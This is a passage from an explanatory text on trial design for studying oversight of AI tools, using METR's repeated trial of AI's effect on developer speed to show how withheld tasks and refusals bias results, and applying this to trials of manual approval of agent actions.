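When the same person uses two versions of an interface, as in a switchback experiment, they can carry habits from one to the other. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, someone who learned from the checklist to look for hidden assumptions might keep doing so with the ordinary display. Balancing the order of the displays keeps this carryover from always favoring the same display, but doesn't remove it.

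### Who agrees to take part

Participants in a randomized trial may not be typical, even though random assignment makes the groups comparable. METR (2026) had this problem when it repeated a trial of how AI affects software developers' speed. The trial measured time rather than errors caught, but trials of oversight could also have atypical participants.

METR's participants were experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. They listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took longer with AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

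| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result clearly shows a speedup. METR nevertheless thinks AI probably made these developers faster and that the true savings were larger than its estimates.

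The main reason is that the developers who expected the most from AI often declined to take part. More developers refused than before because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

This biases the result downward. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it would reduce the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. The developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up. Among the seven that remain, AI would reduce the total from 70 hours to 65, a saving of about 7%. METR can assign those seven tasks at random, but the trial still can't measure the savings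 on the three withheld tasks.

Tasks also went missing from the data after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had banned AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks under the ban. If developers gave up on the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, which would again understate the time AI saved.

Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble reporting how long a task took. Others produced work of different quality with and without AI. If a developer spent the same time on a task with AI but wrote better tests, comparing times would miss the improvement.

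The change from a slowdown to an apparent speedup can't be credited entirely to better AI, because the pay, the participants and the choice of tasks had also changed. Based on conversations with developers, METR believes AI helped more by early 2026, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this trial method as now unreliable.

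METR is considering several alternatives. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept a period without AI. Researchers could also set the tasks themselves, so developers couldn't withhold any, but the work would be less realistic. Or they could assign each developer to use AI for all their tasks or none. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise.

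A trial of manual approval could lose participants in the same way. Developers who normally use auto-approve might refuse to join if they might be assigned to approve every action. Wu and colleagues' survey suggests these developers might click through the extra prompts, in which case a trial without them would overstate how many errors manual approval catches. But if they rarely check anything now, they might benefit most from having to stop, and the trial would understate it.

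Before assigning participants, the company running the trial could use its logs to compare how often volunteers and people who declined had used auto-approve, interrupted the agent or rejected its plans. It could then give more weight to participants who resembled the people who declined. This would miss differences the logs don't record, and it wouldn't work if nobody with a particular working style agreed to take part.
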